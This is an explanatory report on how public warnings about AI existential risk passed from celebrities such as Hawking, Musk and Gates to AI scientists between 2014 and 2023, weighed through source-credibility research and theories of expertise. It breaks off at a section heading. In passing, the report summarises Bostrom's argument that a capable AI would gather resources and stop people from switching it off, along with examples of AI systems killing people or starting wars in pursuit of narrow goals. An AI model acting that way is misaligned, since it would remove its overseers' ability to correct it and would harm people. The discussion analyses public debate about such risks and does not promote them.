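# How the public face of AI risk warnings changed from celebrities to AI scientists, 2014 to 2023

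## The claim, the two groups of warners, and how an audience judges a messenger

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The idea is nearly as old as the computer. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone trace it to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. It reached a mass audience much later, through two waves of public warnings. In 2014 and 2015 the best-known warners were the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. Critics pointed out that all three were famous for work outside AI research. In 2023 the best-known warners were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited researchers in machine learning, the branch of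 AI in which programs learn from data.

Hinton and Bengio became known for their work on deep learning. A deep learning system is a network of simple units, arranged in many layers, that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between units until its outputs fit the examples it is given. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use this method. The Association for Computing Machinery gave Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

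If people took the claim more seriously in 2023, was it because scientists were now making it, or because AI had become more impressive?

### The claim and the warnings

Most of the warnings shared one claim, though their wording varied. People may build machines more capable than themselves, those machines may pursue goals that nobody intended, and people may then be unable to control them. The strong form of the claim concerns superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. The claim often appeared alongside warnings about unemployment, propaganda or autonomous weapons, but a person can accept any of those warnings without accepting it.

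Each part of the claim is open to dispute. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, an online catalogue, lists several objections. It is unclear that AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for humans. Superior competence may not defeat every other form of power in time. The same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, so anyone who uses it has to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. The strength of these objections does not depend on who makes the claim, but most people cannot settle them alone, so they look at the speaker.

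The main public warnings of the two periods were:

- May and December 2014: Hawking, in a newspaper article with three other scientists and then in a BBC interview
- August and October 2014: Musk, on Twitter and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- January 2015: an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, calling for research on robust and beneficial AI
- January 2015: Gates, in an online question-and-answer session
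- March 2023: the same institute's "pause letter", calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model
- May 2023: Hinton, on leaving Google
- 30 May 2023: the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit

In this report, "celebrity warners" are Hawking, Musk, Gates and others like them, and "scientist warners" are the machine learning researchers who gave warnings in 2023. The division is imprecise, because many AI researchers signed the 2015 letter and Musk signed the 2023 pause letter.

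### Source credibility

Source credibility is how far an audience believes a messenger. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan describes a credible source as both expert and trustworthy. An expert is in a position to know the answer, and a trustworthy person will report it honestly. A messenger can easily have one quality without the other. *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) varied the two separately by asking people to value used cars with the help of advisers who differed in mechanical skill and who were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller, or neutral. Dismissing Hawking's warnings because he never worked on AI is a challenge to his expertise. The charge that a company founder talks about dangerous AI in order to sell it concerns trustworthiness, so the founder's technical skill doesn't answer it.

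In the classic experiment on the subject, Hovland and Weiss (1951), *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course four short articles on current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Different students read the same text with different sources named at the end. The submarine article was attributed to either Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, or *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. In an earlier survey, 93.7% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, against 1.3% for *Pravda*. Each article also came in two versions with opposite conclusions, so that neither source was tied to one side. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards, and again four weeks later.

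Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student moved towards the article's conclusion and subtracted those in which a student moved away. The net change was 23.0% of cases for the trusted sources and 6.6% for the distrusted ones. The gap was widest on submarines, where the net change was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. The pattern reversed slightly on the future of cinemas, where a film gossip columnist did better than *Fortune* magazine. The source's name affected whether students accepted the material, but they learned the same number of facts whichever name they saw.

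Four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving the two roughly level. Hovland and Weiss called the rise a "sleeper effect". They suggested that readers remembered some of the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with the source that had made them reject it.

The experiment is suggestive for AI warnings, though its subjects were 61 students who had no choice about what they read. Hovland and Weiss asked only about trustworthiness, but Oppenheimer was plainly an expert on atomic matters too, so the result cannot show which quality persuaded readers. The experiment had no neutral source for comparison, so the result may reflect trust in some sources or distrust of others. Hovland and Weiss also expected no sleeper effect when a speaker and a position are so closely linked that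 people recall them together, as may well happen with someone whose name appears in every news story on the subject.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

While Hovland and Weiss measured what readers do, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what they would be justified in doing. In *Experts* (2001), he considers a novice who has no usable opinion of their own in a field and hears two supposed experts contradict each other. He separates real experts, who hold a substantial body of true beliefs in the field and can apply it to new questions, from "reputational" experts, whom people widely believe to be experts whether or not they are. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments on each side, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of the experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

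Arguments are of limited help to novices, who usually cannot check the premises. But a novice can notice when one side in a debate answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as inconclusive evidence of expertise, because a practised debater can give the same impression.

Agreement among experts looks like firmer ground, and the length of an open letter's list of names is an appeal to it. Goldman shows with elementary probability why the count can mislead. Let H be the claim. When the novice learns that expert X believes H, the strength of that evidence is the ratio

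P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false).

When a second expert, Y, turns out to agree, the novice should multiply this by a further ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

Suppose X is three times as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false, so that X's belief is three-to-one evidence for it. If Y adopts X's opinion 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, Y's agreement adds nothing. If Y would agree 80% of the time were the claim true but only 40% of the time were it false, Y's agreement doubles the evidence to six to one. Y's agreement can therefore add evidence even if Y got the belief from X, as long as Y would have been more likely to disagree had X been wrong, for instance because Y heard X's reasons and looked for flaws in them.

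On this reasoning, a celebrity who repeats an argument from a book adds little to the book's case. The problem also applies to the scientists who gave warnings. Hinton and Bengio spent decades in the same small research community, and Goldman points out that people in one field commonly absorb the views of the same third parties.

Credentials are a special case of agreement, in which established experts certify that someone is competent. The Turing Award is about the strongest credential in computing, but the committee gave it for work on deep learning, not for predicting its consequences.

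An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying. He adds that a whole field can share a bias, for example by overstating its results to outsiders to win funding, and a novice then learns little from the field's agreement.

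Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because novices can eventually check some expert predictions for themselves. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens on the day. Waiting for the outcome is no use when the prediction is human extinction, but a novice can check a warner's record on related questions. Hinton and Bengio kept working on neural networks when many colleagues thought the approach was a dead end, and events proved them right. That record is a good reason to listen to them on what such networks might become able to do, but a weaker reason to trust them on whether people would lose control of the networks.

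### Kinds of expertise

The complaint that the celebrity warners "did not work on AI" assumes that people who work in a field know something that others cannot pick up by reading and talking. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) tried to make that assumption precise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, which distinguishes three levels of expertise. People with no expertise cannot hold a useful conversation with specialists, people with interactional expertise can discuss the work intelligently but cannot do it, and people with contributory expertise can add to the field. In *American Scientist*, a reviewer of their later book names Collins himself as the model of interactional expertise, because he studied gravitational-wave physicists for so long that he could pass for one in conversation but could not do the experiments or the mathematics.

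A person can be a contributory expert without scientific qualifications. Collins and Evans give the example of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, whose hills caught radioactive fallout from the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The farmers had none, but they knew things about sheep and rainwater on those hills that government scientists needed and were reluctant to hear. Collins and Evans also describe "referred expertise", which comes from having contributed to a related science. It lets the head of a large physics project manage specialists in areas where the head has never worked.

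By these standards, Hinton and Bengio had contributory expertise in deep learning. Hawking had contributory expertise in cosmology and, at most, interactional expertise in AI. Referred expertise is the closest fit for Gates, who wrote software before he ran a software company, and perhaps for Musk.

The scientists' advantage shrinks, however, when one considers which fields are relevant. *Against Conflating Expertise*, a forum post prompted by one of the AI risk letters, argues that building AI and understanding its implications take different skills, and that a historian such as Yuval Noah Harari may be better prepared for the second task. A reader replied by asking for cases, other than the printing press, in which outside generalists had predicted an invention's consequences better than specialists. The objection has force, but the claim about AI draws on several kinds of knowledge. Whether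 people can build machines more capable than themselves is largely a technical question, but keeping control of such machines would depend partly on companies, armies and governments, about which computer scientists have no special training.

Vassilis Galanos, who studies the sociology of technology, uses the term "expanding experts" for people who carry authority from one field into another. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) applies it to prestigious intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs who presented AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018, and traces their statements into government policy documents. Galanos writes that they had undeniable expertise in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines an expanding expert more narrowly, as a core scientist who uses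 prestige from one domain to become a spokesperson in another. Hawking fits both definitions, but Musk fits only the broader one.

The label describes where a speaker's authority comes from. It does not show that the speaker is wrong, and it can apply to people other than Hawking and Musk. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos criticises those two for popularising doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming, then examines Hinton's role as a media commentator on existential risk. Hinton was speaking within his field when he described what neural networks could learn, but when he moved on to politics or the fate of humanity, he was arguably expanding beyond it too.

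### Warnings against the speaker's own interest

Audiences give extra weight to people who argue against their own interests. The persuasion chapter of Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a psychology textbook, cites a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues in which a criminal persuaded listeners when he argued for stronger law enforcement. A criminal ordinarily has low credibility, but this one stood to lose from what he recommended, so listeners could not attribute his opinion to self-interest.

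Goldman's ratio explains why this is reasonable as well as common. A car dealer will praise a car whether it is good or bad, so the praise is poor evidence. The dealer would probably tell a customer to avoid the car only if something were wrong with it. By the same logic, a researcher who says that their life's work may be dangerous risks their own reputation, unlike a physicist who says the same about somebody else's work.

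It is hard to tell whether a speaker stands to gain or lose from a warning. Someone who warns about AI can lose money and friends, but can also gain attention, research funds or rules that burden competitors. Telling investors that a technology could overpower humanity also implies that it works. Audiences respond to the interests they believe a speaker has, so accusations about motive matter to the history of these warnings even when they are false.

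### Why the history alone cannot isolate the messenger

Hovland and Weiss could attribute the difference in opinion to the named source because they had kept the article the same. Between 2015 and 2023, much more changed than who was giving the warnings. The celebrated AI systems of early 2015 labelled photographs and played old video games, but by the spring of 2023 millions of people had held conversations with ChatGPT. The wording had changed from a letter about research priorities to a sentence that put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The dates by which people expected human-level AI had also moved closer. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, reports projections of human-level AI within roughly two decades, with many experts expecting machines to far surpass that level soon afterwards. Any of these changes could have made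 people more worried, whoever was speaking.

Hinton and Bengio both cited recent progress in AI as a reason for speaking out. Better systems could therefore have raised public concern directly, by alarming the people who used them, and indirectly, by alarming the scientists whom the public then heard. A rise in concern after May 2023 is consistent with either route. The celebrity warnings may also have had a delayed effect, if people remembered the idea for years but forgot that they had once dismissed the person who voiced it.

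Separating these influences requires experiments that give different people the same warning attributed to different speakers. The historical cases can only show what else changed when the messenger changed. Each case below therefore covers the wording of the warning, the speaker's standing at the time, the motives critics attributed to the speaker, and the response.

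## Hawking's and Musk's warnings of 2014

### The article Hawking wrote with three other scientists

The first of the well-known warnings about AI was a short article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, published in the British newspaper *The Independent* on 1 May 2014. Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Stuart Russell was a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook.

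The Independent published *Stephen Hawking* while the film *Transcendence*, with Johnny Depp as an AI researcher, was in cinemas. The article warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". It said that self-driving cars, phone assistants such as Siri and a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* would probably look minor beside the achievements of the coming decades. It also argued that human intelligence had produced everything civilisation has to offer, so machines that magnified it might help to end war, disease and poverty.

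The article warned that in the near term, armies might use weapons that choose and destroy their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring the economy both great wealth and great dislocation. For the longer term, the article argued that no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. It added that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, as the mathematician Irving Good had realised in 1965. Such a machine might outsmart financial markets, manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. The article said that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

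Hawking and his co-authors wrote that if an alien civilisation announced it would arrive in a few decades, people would not just promise to leave the lights on, but that this was more or less how humanity was treating AI. They saw little serious research on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, and urged readers to ask what could be done now to improve the odds of a good outcome.

The article is mostly about what is possible. Its point about physics shows that machines could surpass the brain, but not that anyone will build such machines, or when. It also gives no reason to expect a superhuman machine to turn against people. It says only that people might be unable to control one, which is a good reason for research but a much weaker claim than a prediction of extinction. Three of the four writers were well qualified to say what the laws of physics allow, but the question of control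 was closer to Russell's field than to theirs.

### How the press credited the article

A casual reader could easily have missed Russell's part in the warning. *The Independent* put only Hawking in the headline and the photograph. It attributed the warning to "a group of leading scientists" in the line below the headline and named his co-authors at the foot of the page.

Other writers shortened the credit further. Four days later, the Neatorama blog post *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence* (Alex, 2014) called the article "his op-ed". In October, The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* called it "his essay". In a 2015 HuffPost article, even James Barrat, who had written a book on the dangers of AI, called Russell a leading AI expert but described him as "a co-signer of Stephen Hawking's May 2014 essay". Barrat also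 counted two Nobel laureates among the recent warners, but of the four authors only Wilczek, not Hawking, was a laureate.

Not everyone did this. The trade magazine Electronic Design named all four authors in the first paragraph of its report, *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*. Institutions tended to put their own people first. MIT News described a version in the Huffington Post as an article co-authored by Professor Tegmark and did not mention Hawking. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk listed Tegmark and Russell ahead of Hawking in *Complacency in the face of AI risk*.

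CSER had a modest stake in the article. According to a University of Cambridge notice (2014), Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the centre's advisory board. The article also named CSER as one of the institutes that were exceptions to the general neglect of the subject. *The Independent*'s author notes listed their university posts but not their connection to CSER. Goldman would have a novice look for this kind of interest.

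These examples are too few to show how most of the press handled the article, but they do show how a warning backed by an AI researcher could be presented as a physicist's. Critics who complained that the celebrities warning about AI had never worked on it were being fair to Hawking, but their complaint didn't apply to the article as a whole. Readers who saw only Hawking's name didn't learn that someone who had worked in the field endorsed the argument, which is the evidence that should have counted most with them.

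### Hawking's BBC interview

Hawking's second warning came almost by chance, when the BBC asked him in December 2014 about an upgrade to the computer he spoke through. He had motor neurone disease, and Intel had just built him a new speech system. It used a basic form of AI, including software from the British company SwiftKey that learned how he thought and suggested his next word. Hawking replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

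In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, Hawking says full AI "would take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster, an idea Good had described in 1965. He adds that humans evolve slowly, so they "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". His second point explains how machines might overtake people, but not why they would then replace people instead of working for them.

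Hawking still said "could", and he acknowledged that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful. But the May article had said that AI might be the last event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", and had called for research. The BBC's report left out the condition, the call for research and the co-authors.

The BBC also quoted a less gloomy view from Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", and he was betting that AI would be a force for good. He also expected full AI within the next few decades, and said that nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or conceivably destroy them. He disagreed with Hawking more about how likely each outcome was than about which outcomes were possible.

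The news agency AFP then asked other academics for their opinions, and Ingham and Mollard (2014), in *Artificial intelligence*, reported that they were divided. One AI specialist in Paris called the warning "over the top" and said that Hawking had no evidence for it. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist at the University of Lausanne, was pleased that someone from the "hard sciences" had spoken out, and added: "I've been saying the same thing for years." Her own warnings had not led news agencies to collect reactions from around Europe. David Reid, a computer scientist at Liverpool Hope University, joked in *Expert Comment* that Hawking had taken time out from researching one kind of singularity, a point of infinite density in a black hole, to comment on another, the moment when AI escapes human control.

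That same month, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) began with the media excitement over Hawking and Musk, then turned to a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. The scientists strongly expected machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person to arrive this century, though they thought the date very hard to predict. Their view supports Hawking's assumption that full AI is achievable but has no bearing on his claim that people would be superseded.

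### Musk's remarks, from June to October 2014

Elon Musk, who ran the electric car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, began his warnings on 17 June 2014, when the business channel CNBC asked about his investments. He said he had put money into two AI companies, DeepMind, which Google had bought that January, and Vicarious, which hoped to build a machine that could think like a person. He said he was not looking for a financial return but wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence", because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there".

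*Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes interview extracts that show how vague the worry still was. Asked what he meant by dangerous, Musk mentioned the film *The Terminator*. Asked what anyone could do about it, he said, "I don't know." When an interviewer suggested escaping to Mars, which SpaceX hopes to settle, he answered that the AI would follow people there pretty quickly.

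Over the first weekend of August, Musk wrote on Twitter that *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, was worth reading, and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also quotes a second tweet, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and called this increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, so Musk was suggesting that humanity's role in history might be to start the superintelligence that would succeed it.

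Musk made the most famous remark on 24 October, at a conference for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk*, when someone in the audience asked him about AI, he guessed that it was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. He added: "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He thought that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison. He was so absorbed in the subject that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat her question.

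After mentioning the demon, Musk warned about overconfidence. In the stories he had in mind, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure that he can control the demon, and "it doesn't work out". The headlines featured the demon, which on its own sounds like a claim that AI will be evil. Musk's point was close to the question of control that Hawking and his co-authors had raised in May, but his language was much more colourful, and he called for regulation where they had wanted research.

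### What the two men took from Bostrom

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) explains why a very capable machine might harm people even if nobody wanted it to, which the article in *The Independent* did not. Bostrom argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a machine could be brilliant at pursuing a trivial aim. Gathering resources and stopping people from switching it off would usually help the machine achieve its aim, whatever that was. If it can also improve itself, it may become too powerful to stop before its makers notice that they gave it the wrong aim. Bostrom concludes that, without careful preparation, catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of building a superintelligence.

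Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine designed to make paperclips, which he described in a paper as early as 2003. As Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, retells it in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, the machine uses up its raw materials and then starts on any other atoms within reach, including those in people.

The book clearly influenced Musk. He named it in the tweet, and Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, reported that his comments came after he had read it. His examples changed too. In June he had talked about *The Terminator*, but by October he was describing a spam filter that might conclude that the best way to get rid of spam was to get rid of people. Geier (2014) used this example in the headline *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*. Musk later told the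 film-maker Werner Herzog about an AI told to maximise the value of an investment portfolio, which buys defence stocks, bets against consumer stocks and starts a war. Both examples are variations on the paperclip machine. However, Musk was worried about AI before the book influenced him, since in June he had already given its danger as the reason for his investments.

It is harder to show that Hawking took anything from the book. *The Independent* published his article about two months before *Superintelligence* came out in Britain. He and his co-authors cited Good, and they credited the word "singularity" to the novelist Vernor Vinge. They named Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute but not Bostrom. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) describes Bostrom as a board member, so Hawking certainly moved in the same circle. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday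 Invention*, a profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, wrote that Hawking and other physicists had "echoed" the book's warning. That fairly describes what they said but does not establish where they got it. Khatchadourian also observed that Bostrom made no great claim to originality in the book, and that he had brought the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of existing ideas. Hawking and Bostrom may have drawn on the same older writers.

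By Goldman's reasoning, Hawking and Musk added little to the case that Good and Bostrom had made. But many people who had never heard of Bostrom learned of the argument from Musk's tweet.

### Scientific fame, business success and the question of motive

Hawking's authority came from physics. Leonardo Impett, a critic of the AI safety movement, writes in the *New Left Review* that popularisers of science are nearly always physicists, usually cosmologists, and groups Hawking with Carl Sagan and Martin Rees. In *Prometheus Wired*, he attributes this to their ability to produce fantasies on a cosmic scale, such as power plants that run on black holes. He adds that the people who worry about AI safety fit the pattern, with "an admixture of wealthy industrialists".

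Musk was a wealthy industrialist, and reporters treated his business record as a qualification. Vaas (2014) introduced the August tweet with a list of his achievements: a design for very fast trains in tubes, a large solar power company, $100 million of his own money for space travel, and Tesla's decision to open its patents. Vaas wrote that such a man "knows a thing or two about the cutting edge", so people would pay attention. Nothing on the list concerned AI. Musk's investments were more relevant, because an investor may learn what a laboratory is working on before outsiders do. BGR's *Elon Musk* cited his decision to invest in an AI company as a reason to take notice. Hawking had no comparable source of information, apart from a co-author who could tell him.

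The same investments raised the question of whether Musk was sincere, since he was funding a technology that he thought might destroy humanity. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, wrote that Musk had a vested interest in AI "but not for reasons you'd expect", and reported his explanation. Some readers on LessWrong, where many people already accepted the danger, were less satisfied. One objected that DeepMind was doing ordinary AI research and that good intentions would not make it safer. Another did not see how owning shares would help Musk keep watch, but conceded that the companies might tell investors things they told nobody else.

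Musk's stake can support opposite conclusions about his motives. An investor who calls for regulation of his own industry seems to be speaking against his interest, but he also gains if people think the technology is powerful. Musk's explanation and the $10 million he gave for safety research in January 2015 fit the first reading but don't rule out the second. By 2017 he had also helped to found OpenAI. Vanity Fair's *Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (2017) reported his view that it was better to try to build superhuman AI first and share it with the world than to leave it in the hands of a technological or government elite, even one that included his friends at Google. Someone who believes this can consistently warn about a technology and race to build it, which makes Musk's motives even harder to infer from his actions.

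Critics also accused Musk of showmanship. HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* asked whether he was "just trying to rile people up", and the Daily Dot asked whether he had caught the Halloween spirit. Hawking's critics mostly accused him of exaggerating or speaking without evidence. In the terms of research on source credibility, critics questioned both men's expertise and Musk's trustworthiness, but seldom Hawking's trustworthiness.

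A vivid warning from a famous person can also harm its own cause. One LessWrong reader's rule of thumb was that anyone who mentions Skynet, the hostile computer network in *The Terminator*, is probably not worth listening to. Another recalled thinking that everyone who feared AI was "a loony" because their arguments were so easy to refute. That reader changed their mind only after reading about the paperclip machine. Others replied that everybody at least knew *The Terminator*, and that fear of it might lead people to better arguments. None of them had evidence beyond their own experience.

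### Musk and Zuckerberg in 2017

The argument over who was entitled to an opinion became personal in July 2017. That month Musk told the US National Governors Association that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". According to Firstpost's *Elon Musk calls Mark Zuckerberg's understanding of artificial intelligence limited*, he also claimed inside knowledge, saying "I have exposure to the very cutting-edge AI" and that people should be really concerned about it.

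During a live broadcast soon afterwards, a viewer who had just watched an interview with Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, for his thoughts on AI (World Economic Forum, 2017). Zuckerberg said that he was optimistic. He said he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and he called what they were doing "pretty irresponsible". He did not name Musk, but Musk replied on Twitter: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited."

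Musk's tweet complained that Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was limited, a complaint others had made about Musk himself. Pedro Domingos, a professor of machine learning at the University of Washington, told *Wired* that many researchers had tried to educate Musk about real and imaginary dangers "but apparently none of it has made a dent". According to Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, Zuckerberg answered the tweet that evening with a post that praised AI's promise for healthcare and self-driving cars and mentioned that a Facebook paper had just won an award at a leading computer vision conference. Vanian took the mention of the award as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding was not so limited.

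Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg did AI research. Musk relied on what he had seen in laboratories, and Zuckerberg on the work of his employees, among them the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, whom he had hired to run Facebook's AI research. Both were claiming something like the referred expertise that Collins and Evans describe in the head of a large physics project. That claim could not settle their disagreement, since they had the same kind of access and had reached opposite conclusions. Their business interests could not settle it either, because both companies needed machine learning, Tesla for its self-driving cars and Facebook for choosing what users saw. The two men had even backed the same start-up. Live Science reported in 2014 that they were among the investors who put $40 million into Vicarious.

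Zuckerberg called the warnings irresponsible because he thought that frightening people about AI might itself do damage, whether or not the warnings were true. To judge whether he was right, one would first need to know whether the warnings had changed what people thought.

### Neri and Cozman's study of Twitter

In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (2020), Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman tried to trace the effect on public discussion. They used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find when people began to associate AI with risk, which risks they had in mind, and what had prompted them.

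They applied the social amplification of risk, a theory that Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988 to explain why public alarm about a hazard is often out of proportion to specialists' estimates of it. In this theory, news of a hazard passes through scientists, journalists, officials and ordinary people, each of whom can strengthen or weaken the message. The reaction may have secondary effects far beyond the original harm, such as higher insurance costs, lost trust in institutions or demands for new rules. Researchers have often applied the theory to disasters, including the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident.

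Neri and Cozman found that people who connected AI with risk mostly had existential risk in mind, and that this image became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, when Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon and Hawking gave his BBC interview. They concluded that experts' public statements, not actual disasters, had been "the real movers" of the perception of risk. They counted new companies and institutes among the secondary effects.

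The timing fits the idea that the celebrity warners put existential risk on the public agenda, but it cannot separate the effects of Musk and Hawking from each other, or from those of Gates and the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which followed in January 2015. Neri and Cozman noted that reconstructing how the message spread would require a further study of the network of users. Fiction may also have contributed. Neri's later book, *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the public's fears partly to comics, television and films, alongside intellectuals and the media.

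What people associate with the risk of AI also differs from what they think of AI. Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) compared posts about AI by ordinary Twitter users with posts by experts. Both groups were positive about AI and optimistic about its progress, though the experts were more negative than the ordinary users. A subject can dominate discussion of AI's dangers even when most discussion of AI is about something else, and someone who shares Musk's remark about the demon may be agreeing with it, arguing with it or laughing at it. The Twitter evidence is therefore good evidence that the warnings got attention, but much weaker evidence that people believed them.

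Neri and Cozman call the people who set off this reaction experts, while Galanos, whose study of the warnings covers only 2014 to 2018, considers their knowledge of AI questionable. They disagree partly about what "expert" means. Goldman's distinction between real and reputational experts allows for both views, because a message can spread on the strength of a reputation unrelated to its subject. Neri and Cozman's account of how the fear spread requires only that the public regarded Hawking and Musk as experts. Counting tweets cannot show whether the two men knew enough about AI to justify that.

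## Gates's warning of January 2015 and the answer from AI researchers

On 28 January 2015, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user called beastcoin asked Bill Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet activity could protect people from it. Gates didn't address encryption. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* printed his five-sentence answer in full. He said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good for people "if we manage it well", but that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Musk and some others, and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

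Headlines went further than Gates's answer. VentureBeat published *Bill Gates says humanity should fear robots* the same day, though he had mentioned neither robots nor extinction. He also gave no reason why a superintelligent machine would be dangerous, whereas Musk had given the example of a spam filter. Quartz noted that in the same session Gates described a Microsoft project called Personal Agent, which would remember everything for its users and help them choose what to pay attention to. This was consistent with his warning, since he expected decades of useful AI before the dangerous kind.

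Unlike Musk, Gates did not call for regulation. *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reports that when a Reddit user asked him in March 2016 whether AI was an existential threat that needed regulating, he replied that he had not seen any concrete proposal. He did favour research. The forum thread *Bill Gates* quotes him calling the problem of powerful AI with conflicting goals "very worthy of study and time", and one reader there noticed that he did not want to stop or slow the technology. By July 2023, when leading AI scientists were giving warnings, Gates was dismissing fears that AI would destroy humanity and thought the outlook "not as grim as some people think", according to *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023).

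### Eric Horvitz's disagreement

Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory, took the opposite view in the same week. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society for AI researchers, had given him its Feigenbaum Prize, and he spoke about the future of AI in a video marking the award. BBC News' *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* quotes him on the fear of losing control of intelligent machines: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected people to be "very proactive" in how they used AI systems. Horvitz was not replying to Gates, though reporters enjoyed the contrast between Microsoft's founder and its research chief. VentureBeat was already describing Horvitz's comments as recent on the day Gates wrote his.

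Horvitz knew far more about AI than Gates did, but he also had a reason to be reassuring. He told the BBC that over a quarter of his unit's attention and resources went to AI, and he called AI the next, if not the last, enduring battlefield for the big technology companies. Gates still sat on Microsoft's board, so he had a similar interest in public confidence in AI. People who judged the two men by expertise would side with Horvitz, but some might side with Gates because his warning went against his own interest.

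Gates and Horvitz disagreed less than the headlines implied. Both thought the problem Gates had warned of deserved study, though Horvitz considered it much less likely to arise. Horvitz accepted that AI would raise legal, ethical and psychological issues, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft research chief says AI ‘will not end human race’*, and he told the BBC that it could invade people's privacy. He told the American broadcaster NPR that he had "mixed feelings" about the singularity. He thought the stakes were high enough to justify work on such scenarios even if their probability was low. According to NPR, he and other scientists had been asking how to design an emergency off switch for a computer that could redesign itself.

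### The reply in Popular Science

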